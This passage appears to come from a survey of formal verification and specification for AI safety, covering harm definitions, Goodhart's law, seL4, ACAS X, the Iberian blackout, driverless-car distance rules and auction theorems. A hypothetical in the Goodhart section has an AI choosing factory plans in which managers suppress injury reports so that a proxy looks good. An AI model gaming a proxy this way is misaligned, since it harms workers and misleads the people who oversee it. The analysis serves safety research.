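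Cancer develops inside the blanket. The surroundings add almost nothing to a prediction of its course, and the patient dies with the boundary intact. To prevent the death, an AI would have to reach inside, which the rule forbids. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple accepted this because he wanted only enough constraints to make humanity's survival very likely, and cancer does not threaten that. But a surgeon also crosses the boundary, so a hospital could use the rule only with an exception for consent, and consent would then need a formal definition too.

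Other harms arrive through channels that are already open. People breathe and drink all day, so *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests separate rules for clean air and clean water, plus a few others. Manipulation reaches people through hearing, like any other speech.

Bodies also move. If the model's variables describe fixed cubes of space, and a man may walk left or right, no fixed set of cubes contains exactly the man in both cases. Modellers can attach variables to the man instead, but then the model must already be able to track what is part of him.

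*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises the broader objection that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. This is too strong as a general claim, since a short list is enough for an AI that can only open and close a tap. The objection is much more plausible for an AI that can found companies and design machines, because every new kind of action may allow harms that the list doesn't cover.

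### Two definitions of harm and one crash

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a definition of harm itself, based on a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. It gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and adds a *default utility*, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the action, compared with some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

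They test this on a self-driving car that is on course to hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured (utility 0.5). A collision would have injured him much more severely (utility 0), and without any crash he would have been unhurt (utility 1), which is the default.

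In the manufacturer's model, the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. The definition of causation lets the analyst hold fixed something that actually happened, here that the car did not hit the stationary car. With that fixed, doing nothing would have left Bob unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. The harm is not strict, because doing nothing would actually have been worse. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

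Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm as the utility a person loses compared with what would have happened under a default action, counting only losses. Applying their basic formula to the same crash gives a similar dependence on the alternative:

| Alternative to steering into the fence | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | harm, but not strict harm | 0 |
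| Alerting Bob, who avoids the crash | strict harm | 0.5 |

If we set the default utility to 0.5 on the grounds that a driver in such danger cannot expect better, there is no harm under the first definition.

A program can evaluate both definitions, so the vagueness of the word "harm" does not by itself prevent checking. But someone must first supply the options, the utilities and the default. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and do not claim to settle Bob's dispute. In their example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he could expect one, but not in much of Europe. Lawmakers can set a default for cars, but a general-purpose assistant would need one for every situation in which it gives advice.

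These definitions also require more of the world model. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a rule against raising the probability of death accepts both. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills nobody. Survival rates don't show this difference, so the model has to represent what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

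*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes handling disputed definitions by blocking an action if the probability that it violates the specification is above a threshold under at least one plausible interpretation. This works when refusing to act is safe. In the crash, Bob's interpretation rules out the fence, which leaves only the collision.

### Goodhart's law

When a concept is too vague to formalise, designers often use a measurable proxy instead. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

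Suppose an AI chooses among 10,000 plans for running a factory, and the proxy for harm is the number of injuries workers report in a year. In 9,990 of the plans, the reports are accurate and the number of injuries is spread evenly between 5 and 50. In each of the other ten, managers punish workers for reporting, so workers report only 2 of 60 injuries. Across all the plans, the correlation between reported and actual injuries is about 0.99. Yet an AI that minimises reported injuries always chooses one of the ten worst plans.

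Limiting the number of reported injuries is safer than telling an AI to minimise it, because the AI can satisfy a limit completely. About a third of the plans with accurate reporting stay within a limit of 20 reported injuries, so an AI that picks at random among all the plans within the limit chooses a bad one only about 0.3% of the time. The AI may still choose a bad plan if it looks for the cheapest one within the limit and punishing reports is cheap. The same problem arises if the limit is too strict, since only the ten bad plans have fewer than 5 reported injuries.

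A rule is sufficient for safety if harm never occurs while the rule holds. This is stronger than correlation, because an optimiser cannot find an exception however many plans it searches. The 80-decibel limit is sufficient to protect hearing. A rule based on reported injuries is not sufficient, but it would be if it counted every injury in the model, reported or not.

Designers can look for exceptions in advance. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to generate surprising consequences and counterexamples. This search has to be about as strong as the planner's. Inspecting 100 random plans for the factory has about a 10% chance of finding one of the ten bad ones. Searching for the plan with the fewest reported injuries finds one immediately, provided the inspector then checks how many workers were actually hurt.

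For AI systems that maximise a reward, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many bits of information a safe reward function must contain about the true one, and concludes that the number is large. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad tells us nothing about the others. Many physical harms don't fit this assumption. If 100 decibels damage hearing, so do 101, and a single limit covers both.

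### Does an incomplete specification matter?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can specify harm completely if harm is defined outside the specification. The proof treats the truth about harm as a random variable *O* and the specification as another, *I*. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain the truth is, and the mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem says that

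*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

whenever *O* is external to the specification and uncertain. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young's summary of the wider project, adds that more data or better learning algorithms cannot close the gap.

Information theory guarantees "at most" for any two variables, with equality exactly when *I* determines *O*. The strict inequality therefore means that the specification leaves some cases of harm undecided, and this has to follow from the assumption that harm is external. That assumption is not enough, because a specification can exactly capture an external fact, such as whether the tub holds more than 180 litres. The conclusion does follow for a concept that stays ambiguous after every description, as "harm" may, but then the ambiguity is a premise and not a mathematical result. Young suggests estimating the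 ambiguity from how often people disagree about cases such as medical triage.

An incomplete specification may still be sufficient. Suppose the noise in a workshop exceeds a limit of 80 decibels on half of all days, and damages someone's hearing on half of those days but never on days within the limit. Damage then occurs on a quarter of days, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the noise exceeded the limit supplies 0.31 bits, or 38% of the total. The limit is a poor guide to which days cause damage, but keeping to it prevents all of the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that an omission is dangerous only if optimising the written criterion can select behaviour that violates what people intended.

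Incompleteness matters more as a specification's intended scope grows. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks would take over a million lines of code to specify, and adds that people may not agree on what to specify. Engineers in system safety long avoided both problems by counting only physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure to include systemic harms, the ways AI can reinforce existing disadvantages. A wider definition would cover these harms, but a model of a machine and its surroundings has no variables to express them.

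Young's remedy is to limit a robot's speed, force and reach in its hardware, whatever its software does. These limits are also specifications, and they can be stated without the word "harm". Like the decibel limit, they protect people only from injuries that need more speed, force or reach than the limits allow.

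## Engineered systems and the people around them

Engineers design computer processors to follow written rules, so a mathematical model of a program running on one can be almost exact. Models become less accurate as they include the machine the computer controls, the weather around it, and the people who use it or get in its way.

### Software that withstood hackers

An operating system's *kernel* controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, and according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, no other publicly available software has undergone as much formal verification. Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that everything the code does agrees with a formal specification. They also proved that a program running on the kernel can never gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change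 data without permission. In a suitably configured system, it also cannot read other programs' data without permission.

These theorems cover every request that a program could make to the kernel, so they hold even for hostile software and don't require a model of how hackers think.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In 2013 a "red team" of professional hackers broke into the original software of the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and directs a separate flight computer. They put communication and cryptography into separate components on top of seL4 and left the camera software in an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to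 have security holes.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in mid-flight. The organisers had given them all the code and documentation and full control of the Linux part, and a virus came in on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the programme's research drone. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that they had failed too.

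The proofs hold only if the hardware behaves as the model describes and nobody can guess the cryptographic key. The developers excluded radio jamming and *timing channels*, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, lists several security properties that HACMS researchers proved for the whole system, such as protection against malformed messages. seL4's developers, however, write that most of the software on the vehicles was unverified, and that the link between the theorems and the security analysis of the whole system remained informal. Their method also works only for properties that follow from keeping components apart. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone or by runtime monitoring alone.

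None of the theorems is about flying, so someone at the ground station with the right key could fly the helicopter into a hill without any command violating the specification.

Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the descent, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, in one analysis, software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

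He takes the case as a sign that proofs will not reach physical outcomes any time soon. The case supports a weaker conclusion, because the engineers did not try to prove anything about the descent. A theorem that the lander touches down gently would need limits on the wind, air density and the strength of every cable. Engineers can measure these, and the theorem would be as reliable as their measurements. Ammann instead argues that verifying the software of all critical systems would be a large gain even if the method never went further.

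### A pilot and five seconds

Ammann excludes problems that depend on particular individuals, but she also argues for sound over-approximation. Taken together, these positions allow a model to include people if their actions average out, or if someone can specify limits that each person will stay within. Read strictly and on its own, the exclusion would rule out aircraft cockpits, where one pilot's reaction can decide the outcome.

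*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses limits in its analysis of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, to descend or to refrain from either, but never to turn. The specification is that another aircraft, the "intruder", never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

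In the model, the pilot has up to five seconds to respond to most advisories. During that time she may accelerate upwards or downwards within a fixed limit, even in the wrong direction. After that she must accelerate towards the advised rate of climb or descent at a quarter of g or more, though she may do more than the advisory asks. The researchers used these limits to work out where an intruder would be safe from every path her aircraft could take. They proved the result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

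In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line and never changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues say such assumptions make the verification possible but weaken the guarantee.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that stores scores for 648 billion situations. Its designers computed the table by weighing the danger of a collision against the nuisance of disturbing pilots. The researchers compared the table with their proven conditions, which took a computer cluster about eight days. They counted a situation as a *counterexample* if the table's advice failed the condition and some other available advice would have met it.

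The first comparison produced about 15 billion counterexamples. The designers of ACAS X considered many of them false alarms, because the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which also allows advice that later advice can still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how freely the pilot could behave.

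In one case from the first comparison, two aircraft approach each other head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet a second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing. If neither changes course, their altitudes cross about ten seconds later, while they are still some 1,900 feet apart, and they pass safely. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. If she levels off at once and no further advice follows, the intruder descends to almost exactly her altitude just as the two aircraft meet. The ACAS X team had independently found the same fault in simulations and was already correcting it.

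In one counterexample to the second condition, both aircraft are initially descending. The intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster, and the table's advice to the pilot is to keep descending. By the time the pilot can respond to any new advice, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent will prevent a near-collision, although advice to climb at the outset would have prevented it.

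Many counterexamples are less alarming because advice can fail the conditions and still be safe, and because pilots who are climbing or descending fast tend to level off, contrary to the assumption of straight flight. On the other hand, the researchers checked only the situations stored in the table, not those in between, and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. They tested the table very thoroughly but did not verify ACAS X as a whole.

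Giving the pilot more freedom leaves fewer situations in which any advice is provably safe. If the pilot responds immediately, no available advice meets the first condition in 10.4 billion situations. If she may take five seconds and accelerate at up to 0.5 g in the meantime, the number rises to 13.5 billion.

Some real pilots will still exceed the limits. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, after air traffic control and the older system, TCAS, gave conflicting advice. The model doesn't cover a pilot who follows the controller instead of the system, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. The assumption about the intruder is easier to relax. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treat the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make independent decisions, and prove that under certain conditions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

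### A grid with millions of users

An electricity grid has far more people in it than a cockpit, and that makes their combined behaviour easier to predict. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, their total use is 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. In general, the standard deviation of the total is

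σ √( *n* (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*) )

where *n* is the number of households, σ is the standard deviation for one of them, and *r* is the correlation between any two. With *r* = 0 this gives 1 megawatt. With *r* = 0.01 it gives 100 megawatts, a tenth of the total, and adding more households no longer makes that share any smaller.

Averaging still works, however, if the modeller knows what makes people act together. Grid operators know many of these causes. For example, nightfall and cold weather raise demand in millions of homes at once, but forecasters can predict both. Ammann's rule therefore works well for the demand side of a grid.

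On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, the blackout was the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators. Their findings show how well the operators' models described the grid's behaviour.

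Forecasting demand helps operators balance it with supply, which keeps the grid's frequency steady. They control voltage separately, mainly through *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in its equipment. Generators that absorb reactive power lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it.

On that day operators had reduced the load on some lines to damp oscillations in the grid. This worked but raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. At 12:32:57 generators in Granada with an output of 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in five provinces a second after that. The grid lost generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds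 after the first disconnection, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected as well.

The grid's automatic defences started, but they work by disconnecting customers, which helps when there is too little power. Here the problem was too much voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise it further. Spanish engineers could have connected more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to do so by hand. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

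Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, explained that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator met its legal obligations. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power plants had not absorbed or supplied reactive power as the rules required. Many protection settings, which determine when a generator disconnects, either broke the rules or did not suit the grid. The model therefore excluded behaviour that was happening. The medicine store's limit of "3%, whatever came before" failed in the same way, because it held only as long as nobody panicked.

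The calculations also left out failures that cause one another. Grid operators normally apply the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single important component. In a world model, this is a nondeterministic list of single failures. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that the accumulated circumstances went far beyond the criterion.

Averaging has the same weakness with small generators. ENTSO-E cites data from an inverter company showing that units of less than 1 megawatt, such as solar panels on houses, also disconnected as the voltage rose. Demand from a million households averages out because they choose independently when to boil a kettle, but if their inverters all disconnect at the same voltage, the grid loses their combined output at once, as it would if one very large power plant disconnected.

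Who was to blame is still in dispute, and ENTSO-E did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasised that, according to the panel's report, every analysis had shown that the system met all the security criteria. It added that the report identified no cause attributable to the operator. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reported that the government's investigators had found planning failures and too little capacity to control voltage. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, noted that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

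Red Eléctrica's defence is the most troubling part for modelling. If every analysis showed that the system met the criteria half a minute before it collapsed, the criteria were not enough to ensure safety.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective control of voltage. The physics of voltage is well understood, so the blackout does not show that grids are beyond modelling. A more cautious model could have assumed that some generators would not help with voltage and would disconnect too early. To pass under those assumptions, a plan would have needed more units to control voltage, or a larger margin below the disconnection point. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420. According to ENTSO-E, the remedies are already technically feasible. However, an AI that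 planned the grid and proved its plans safe under Red Eléctrica's assumptions could still have proposed the same schedule and had it accepted.

### How much distance to keep

Averaging over drivers is of little use on a road, because one driver can cause a crash. Dickson uses driverless cars as his test case for formal methods in the physical world. Companies have spent heavily on these cars and lives depend on them, yet none comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash.

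Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* why no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from hitting it. A rule against getting into such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". "Never be in a crash" is therefore not a satisfiable specification, in the previous section's sense.

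*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model developed at the company Mobileye, requires that a car never cause a crash and that it make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This is weaker than requiring that the car never be in a crash. RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law. It expresses five common-sense rules in mathematics, such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is poor.

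The rule about hitting someone from behind requires a safe distance. The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the car behind takes some time to react, speeds up in the meantime, and then brakes only gently. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*ᶠ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the reaction time, *a* the greatest acceleration of the rear car while it is reacting, *b* the least braking it will then apply, and *B* the greatest braking of the front car. The safe distance is

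*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − (*v*ᶠ)² / 2*B*

or zero, if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), ρ is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 metres in the half second, plus another 0.25 metres because it is speeding up. It is now moving at 31 metres a second and needs 31²/8, or 120.1 metres, to stop. In total it covers 135.4 metres. The front car stops within 30²/16, or 56.25 metres. The difference, 79.1 metres, is the distance the rear car has to keep.

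Comparing only the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. After their speeds match, the front car stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car in front is by induction. The distance is safe at the start. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car must at that moment begin its *proper response*, which limits its acceleration during the reaction time and then requires it to brake at *b* or harder. By the definition of the safe distance, this response avoids a collision, and it continues until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then applies from the beginning. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, the prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS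 X, and proves that it prevents collisions.

A car can calculate separately how much acceleration each neighbour allows, then obey the strictest limit. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If a car also had a duty to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The verifier would then have to consider all the cars together, which takes much more computation.

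The theorem assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 metres, and a rear car 79 metres behind that does the worst the rule permits will hit it at about 34 km/h. A rear car that reacts faster or brakes harder than the rule demands may still avoid the crash, but the proof no longer covers that case.

A designer can raise the limit on the front car's braking, which makes the model sounder but lengthens the required distance. For the same speeds and reaction time, and for cars 5 metres long that all keep exactly the required distance, the formula gives:

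| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
| 12 m/s² | 98 m | 1,050 |
| no limit | 135 m | 770 |

Without a limit on how hard cars can brake, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. But the result is still useful, unlike the vacuous bound for a medicine store with unlimited panic. The road keeps more than half its capacity, because the worst a car ahead can do in this model is stop instantly.

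Human drivers often keep smaller gaps than these. If 2,000 cars an hour pass along one lane at 30 metres a second, there is one every 54 metres, and the average gap between them is 49 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the formula would require 103 metres. The theorem still holds, because it needs the driverless car to keep its own distance and the car in front to stay within the braking limit. It does not rule out a driver who follows too closely hitting the driverless car from behind, because the driverless car would not have caused that crash.

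Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if all road users follow the rules and stay within the limits, no accidents will occur. On a lane this full, most drivers do not meet that condition.

RSS also depends on a judgement about what is reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A verifier can check whether a car kept a distance of 79 metres, but someone has to decide whether a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² has made a reasonable mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers after public discussion.

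Finally, the car has to detect other cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the chance of a fatal accident to be at most one in a billion per hour, and they propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If the two fail independently and each fails about once in 32,000 hours, a rate a company can test for, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But if fog blinds both systems at once, their failures are correlated and the calculation is much too optimistic, as it was for the households on the grid.

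### What the mileage can show

A theorem that assumes limits on human behaviour needs evidence that people stay within them. Companies can also skip the theorem and count crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why this "miles driven" approach takes so long. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving, which at 30 miles an hour is one per 30 million miles. By the same calculation as for the medicine store's spike-free days, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is a thousand times safer would take about 90 billion miles.

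Less serious crashes are more frequent, so statistics about them become reliable much sooner. Using them as evidence about deaths, however, assumes a stable relation between minor and fatal crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt a similar assumption about *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over. They expect the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident to fail in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. A company could also collect easy miles on empty roads, and miles driven before any software change may no longer be valid evidence.

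Mileage does have one advantage over the theorem. It includes what happened when drivers did things like brake too hard or reverse on a hill, without anyone having to list those actions in advance. But it covers only the roads where the cars drove.

### What enforces a limit

Judging by these cases, a good first test is whether people's behaviour averages out or stays within limits. Electricity demand, pilots and drivers pass. The software case doesn't need the test, because seL4's proofs cover anything a hostile program can do. But the test doesn't show whether a limit will hold, which depends on what enforces it.

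Physical limits guarantee some of these assumptions. The strength and power of an aircraft limit how sharply a pilot can climb, and the grip of the tyres limits how hard a driver can brake. If no car on ordinary tyres could brake harder than 12 m/s², then using the 98-metre distance in the table would replace an assumption about drivers with one about tyres and road surfaces, and would add 19 metres. But a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far faster than its tyres could stop it, and only the 135-metre distance covers that case.

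Training and law enforce other limits, but less reliably. No physical mechanism makes a pilot respond within five seconds. Spain had rules on reactive power, but ENTSO-E found that a power plant faced no economic consequences for breaking them. A modeller who had checked the penalties might have doubted that all plants were complying. The remedy would then have been either to widen the model to include violations and build a more expensive grid that could tolerate them, or to enforce the rules better so that the existing model was accurate.

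Limits that rest on habit are the weakest, because habits can change in response to the AI itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of human traffic that predicts one driving program's accident rate to within one in a billion. The company then installs a new program that, with a probability of one in a hundred million, makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses the people around it and leads to a crash. The simulator may have no model of this confusion, since the old program never caused it. In that case, its accuracy with the old program would not show how people will react to the new one.

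## Markets, economies and politics

Markets and elections consist of people reacting to one another, and their reactions have no physical limit like the capacity of a pipe or the grip of a tyre. Most of the useful theorems that economists and programmers have proved about both concern the rules and don't assume what people will do under them. A stock exchange can guarantee that it fills the best orders first, whatever orders arrive, but to guarantee that prices will not halve by noon, it would need a model of which orders will arrive.

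### A bid that cannot go wrong

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only bidders for a painting that is worth 100 euros to Anna. She gains 100 euros minus Ben's bid if she wins, and nothing if she loses.

| Ben's bid | Anna bids 80 | Anna bids 100 | Anna bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
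| 70 | gains 30 | gains 30 | gains 30 |
| 90 | 0 | gains 10 | gains 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | loses 10 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna values a painting at 100 and bids against Ben in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. If she bids 80 instead of 100, the result changes only when Ben bids between 80 and 100, and she then misses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. If she bids 120, the result changes only when Ben bids between 100 and 120, and she then overpays. The same argument works for any numbers, so bidding her true value is never worse than any other bid. William Vickrey proved this in 1961, and *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) restates, for any number of rivals, that truthful bidding is safe "whatever the other bidders do".

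The world model includes every bid Ben could make, so the proof needs no assumptions about how he chooses one. It holds whether he bids greedily, carelessly or is a program searching for the bid that hurts Anna most. Similarly, seL4's theorems cover every request a hostile program could make to the kernel. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2016) presents a version of the proof that a computer can check.

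Anna's guarantee doesn't protect the seller. If Ben bids zero, Anna gets the painting for free, and they could arrange that beforehand. The guarantee also assumes that the painting is worth 100 euros to her whatever Ben thinks of it. If Ben is an art dealer and his bid is low because the painting is a forgery, she will have paid more than it is worth to her.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of more than 1,300 machine-checked theorems about economics, including Vickrey's. It also contains Roger Myerson's theorem about which auction earns the seller the most on average. Unlike Vickrey's theorem, Myerson's needs a model of the buyers. If there are two buyers, and the painting's value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros, independently of the other, a plain second-price auction earns 33 euros on average, and a minimum price of 50 raises this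 to 42. If the values really lie between 0 and 50, the seller who sets that minimum sells nothing, whereas the plain auction would have earned about 17 on average. Bei and colleagues warn that small changes in assumptions can alter whether a theorem holds, and that people still have to check that a formal statement captures the intended economics.

The library contains a proof that elections cannot give voters the guarantee that the second-price auction gives Anna. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule without a lottery sometimes rewards a voter for misstating her preferences, provided at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result. For example, a supporter of a small party may do better by voting for her second choice. An AI therefore cannot design such a rule that meets the specification "honest voting is always safe".

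### What an exchange can promise

Many stock exchanges open the day with a call auction, in which they collect orders for a while and then match them at one price. Regulators require the result to be *fair*, meaning that an order trades only if every more competitive order has traded in full. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) presents a matching program and a proof, checked with the proof checker Coq, that its result is fair and trades as many shares as any single price allows. The theorem holds for every set of orders with distinct labels and arrival times.

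Even this short list of requirements involves a choice between a single price and the largest possible volume. Suppose two buyers offer 100 and 60 for a share and two sellers ask for 50 and 90. If the first buyer trades with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, both shares are sold, but at different prices. At any single price, at most one share can be sold. No program can guarantee both, so the exchange has to decide which matters more.

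Garg and colleagues also proved that any two fair matchings with the same total volume give each order the same number of shares. A regulator can therefore run the verified program on an exchange's orders and treat any difference from the exchange's own matching as a sign of a possible error. The researchers tried this on one day's data for the 100 largest stocks on a real exchange and found differences in three. In each case the exchange had failed to fill a sell order that had no minimum price, and its records contained an update with exactly the time and price of the auction. The researchers suspect that the exchange's own system made these updates, possibly under a rule they did not know. If there was such a rule, the specification was incomplete and the exchange had done nothing wrong.

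The theorem does not prevent a crash. If every shareholder orders the exchange to sell at whatever price it can get, the verified program will match those orders fairly and the price will collapse. Kolly and Segerie use price crashes to explain Knightian uncertainty. Analysts can describe ordinary price movements with a standard model such as Black–Scholes, but nobody can put a probability on a once-in-a-generation crash, and a world model still has to allow for one.

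Some guarantees hold even in a model that allows a crash of any size. A fund that holds 30% of its money in shares and 70% in cash, and owes nothing, cannot lose more than 30% as long as its bank doesn't fail, because a share cannot be worth less than zero. A fund that borrows as much as it owns and puts everything into shares loses all its own money when prices halve. Like the medicine store that held 30 units for 30 days, the first fund is safe because it chose a position that can withstand anything the model allows.

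### Eight million dollars for nothing

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code, usually with nobody able to reverse a payment. MakerDAO, one of the largest systems built from smart contracts, lends a digital currency called Dai, which it tries to keep worth one dollar. Borrowers deposit another currency, such as ether, worth more than the loan. If the deposit loses too much value, the contract auctions it to recover the Dai. Before launching a new version in November 2019, the developers proved that the compiled code of the core contracts met a formal specification.

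On 12 March 2020, as markets panicked about the pandemic, ether lost more than a third of its value in a day, and the system began to auction off deposits. Network fees soared because so many people were trying to move money, and most of the programs that normally bid in these auctions could not get their bids through. A few bidders found that they had no competition, offered zero, and received ether worth more than eight million dollars. This left the system several million dollars short of the value it needed to back its currency.

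The contracts gave each deposit to the highest bidder, as the specification required, but the highest bid was zero. The proof did not cover the assumption that at least two bidders would be able to compete, and that assumption failed. A crowded network prevented competition, causing the same problem for the seller as the friendly arrangement between Anna and Ben did in the second-price auction.

The developers could have specified a minimum price, since the system already tracked the price of ether. But some deposits might then not have sold during the crash, leaving the system holding a falling currency. The developers later switched to auctions in which the price starts high and falls, and which have to restart if it falls too far. This rules out giveaways, but no proof about the code could ensure that anyone will buy.

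### Tax law as a program

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for the parts of the law that amount to calculation. Statutes tend to state a general rule followed by exceptions, and sometimes exceptions to the exceptions, and Catala lets programmers write them the same way. Suppose a law pays households 100 euros a month for each child. A first exception excludes households that earn more than 60,000 euros a year, and a second restores the payment for disabled children. A household that earns 70,000 euros and has one disabled child receives 100 euros a month, because the second exception overrides the first. The paper includes a proof, checked in the proof checker F*, that translating a Catala program into a simpler language preserves its meaning. It also uses Catala to express sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and the rules for French family benefits.

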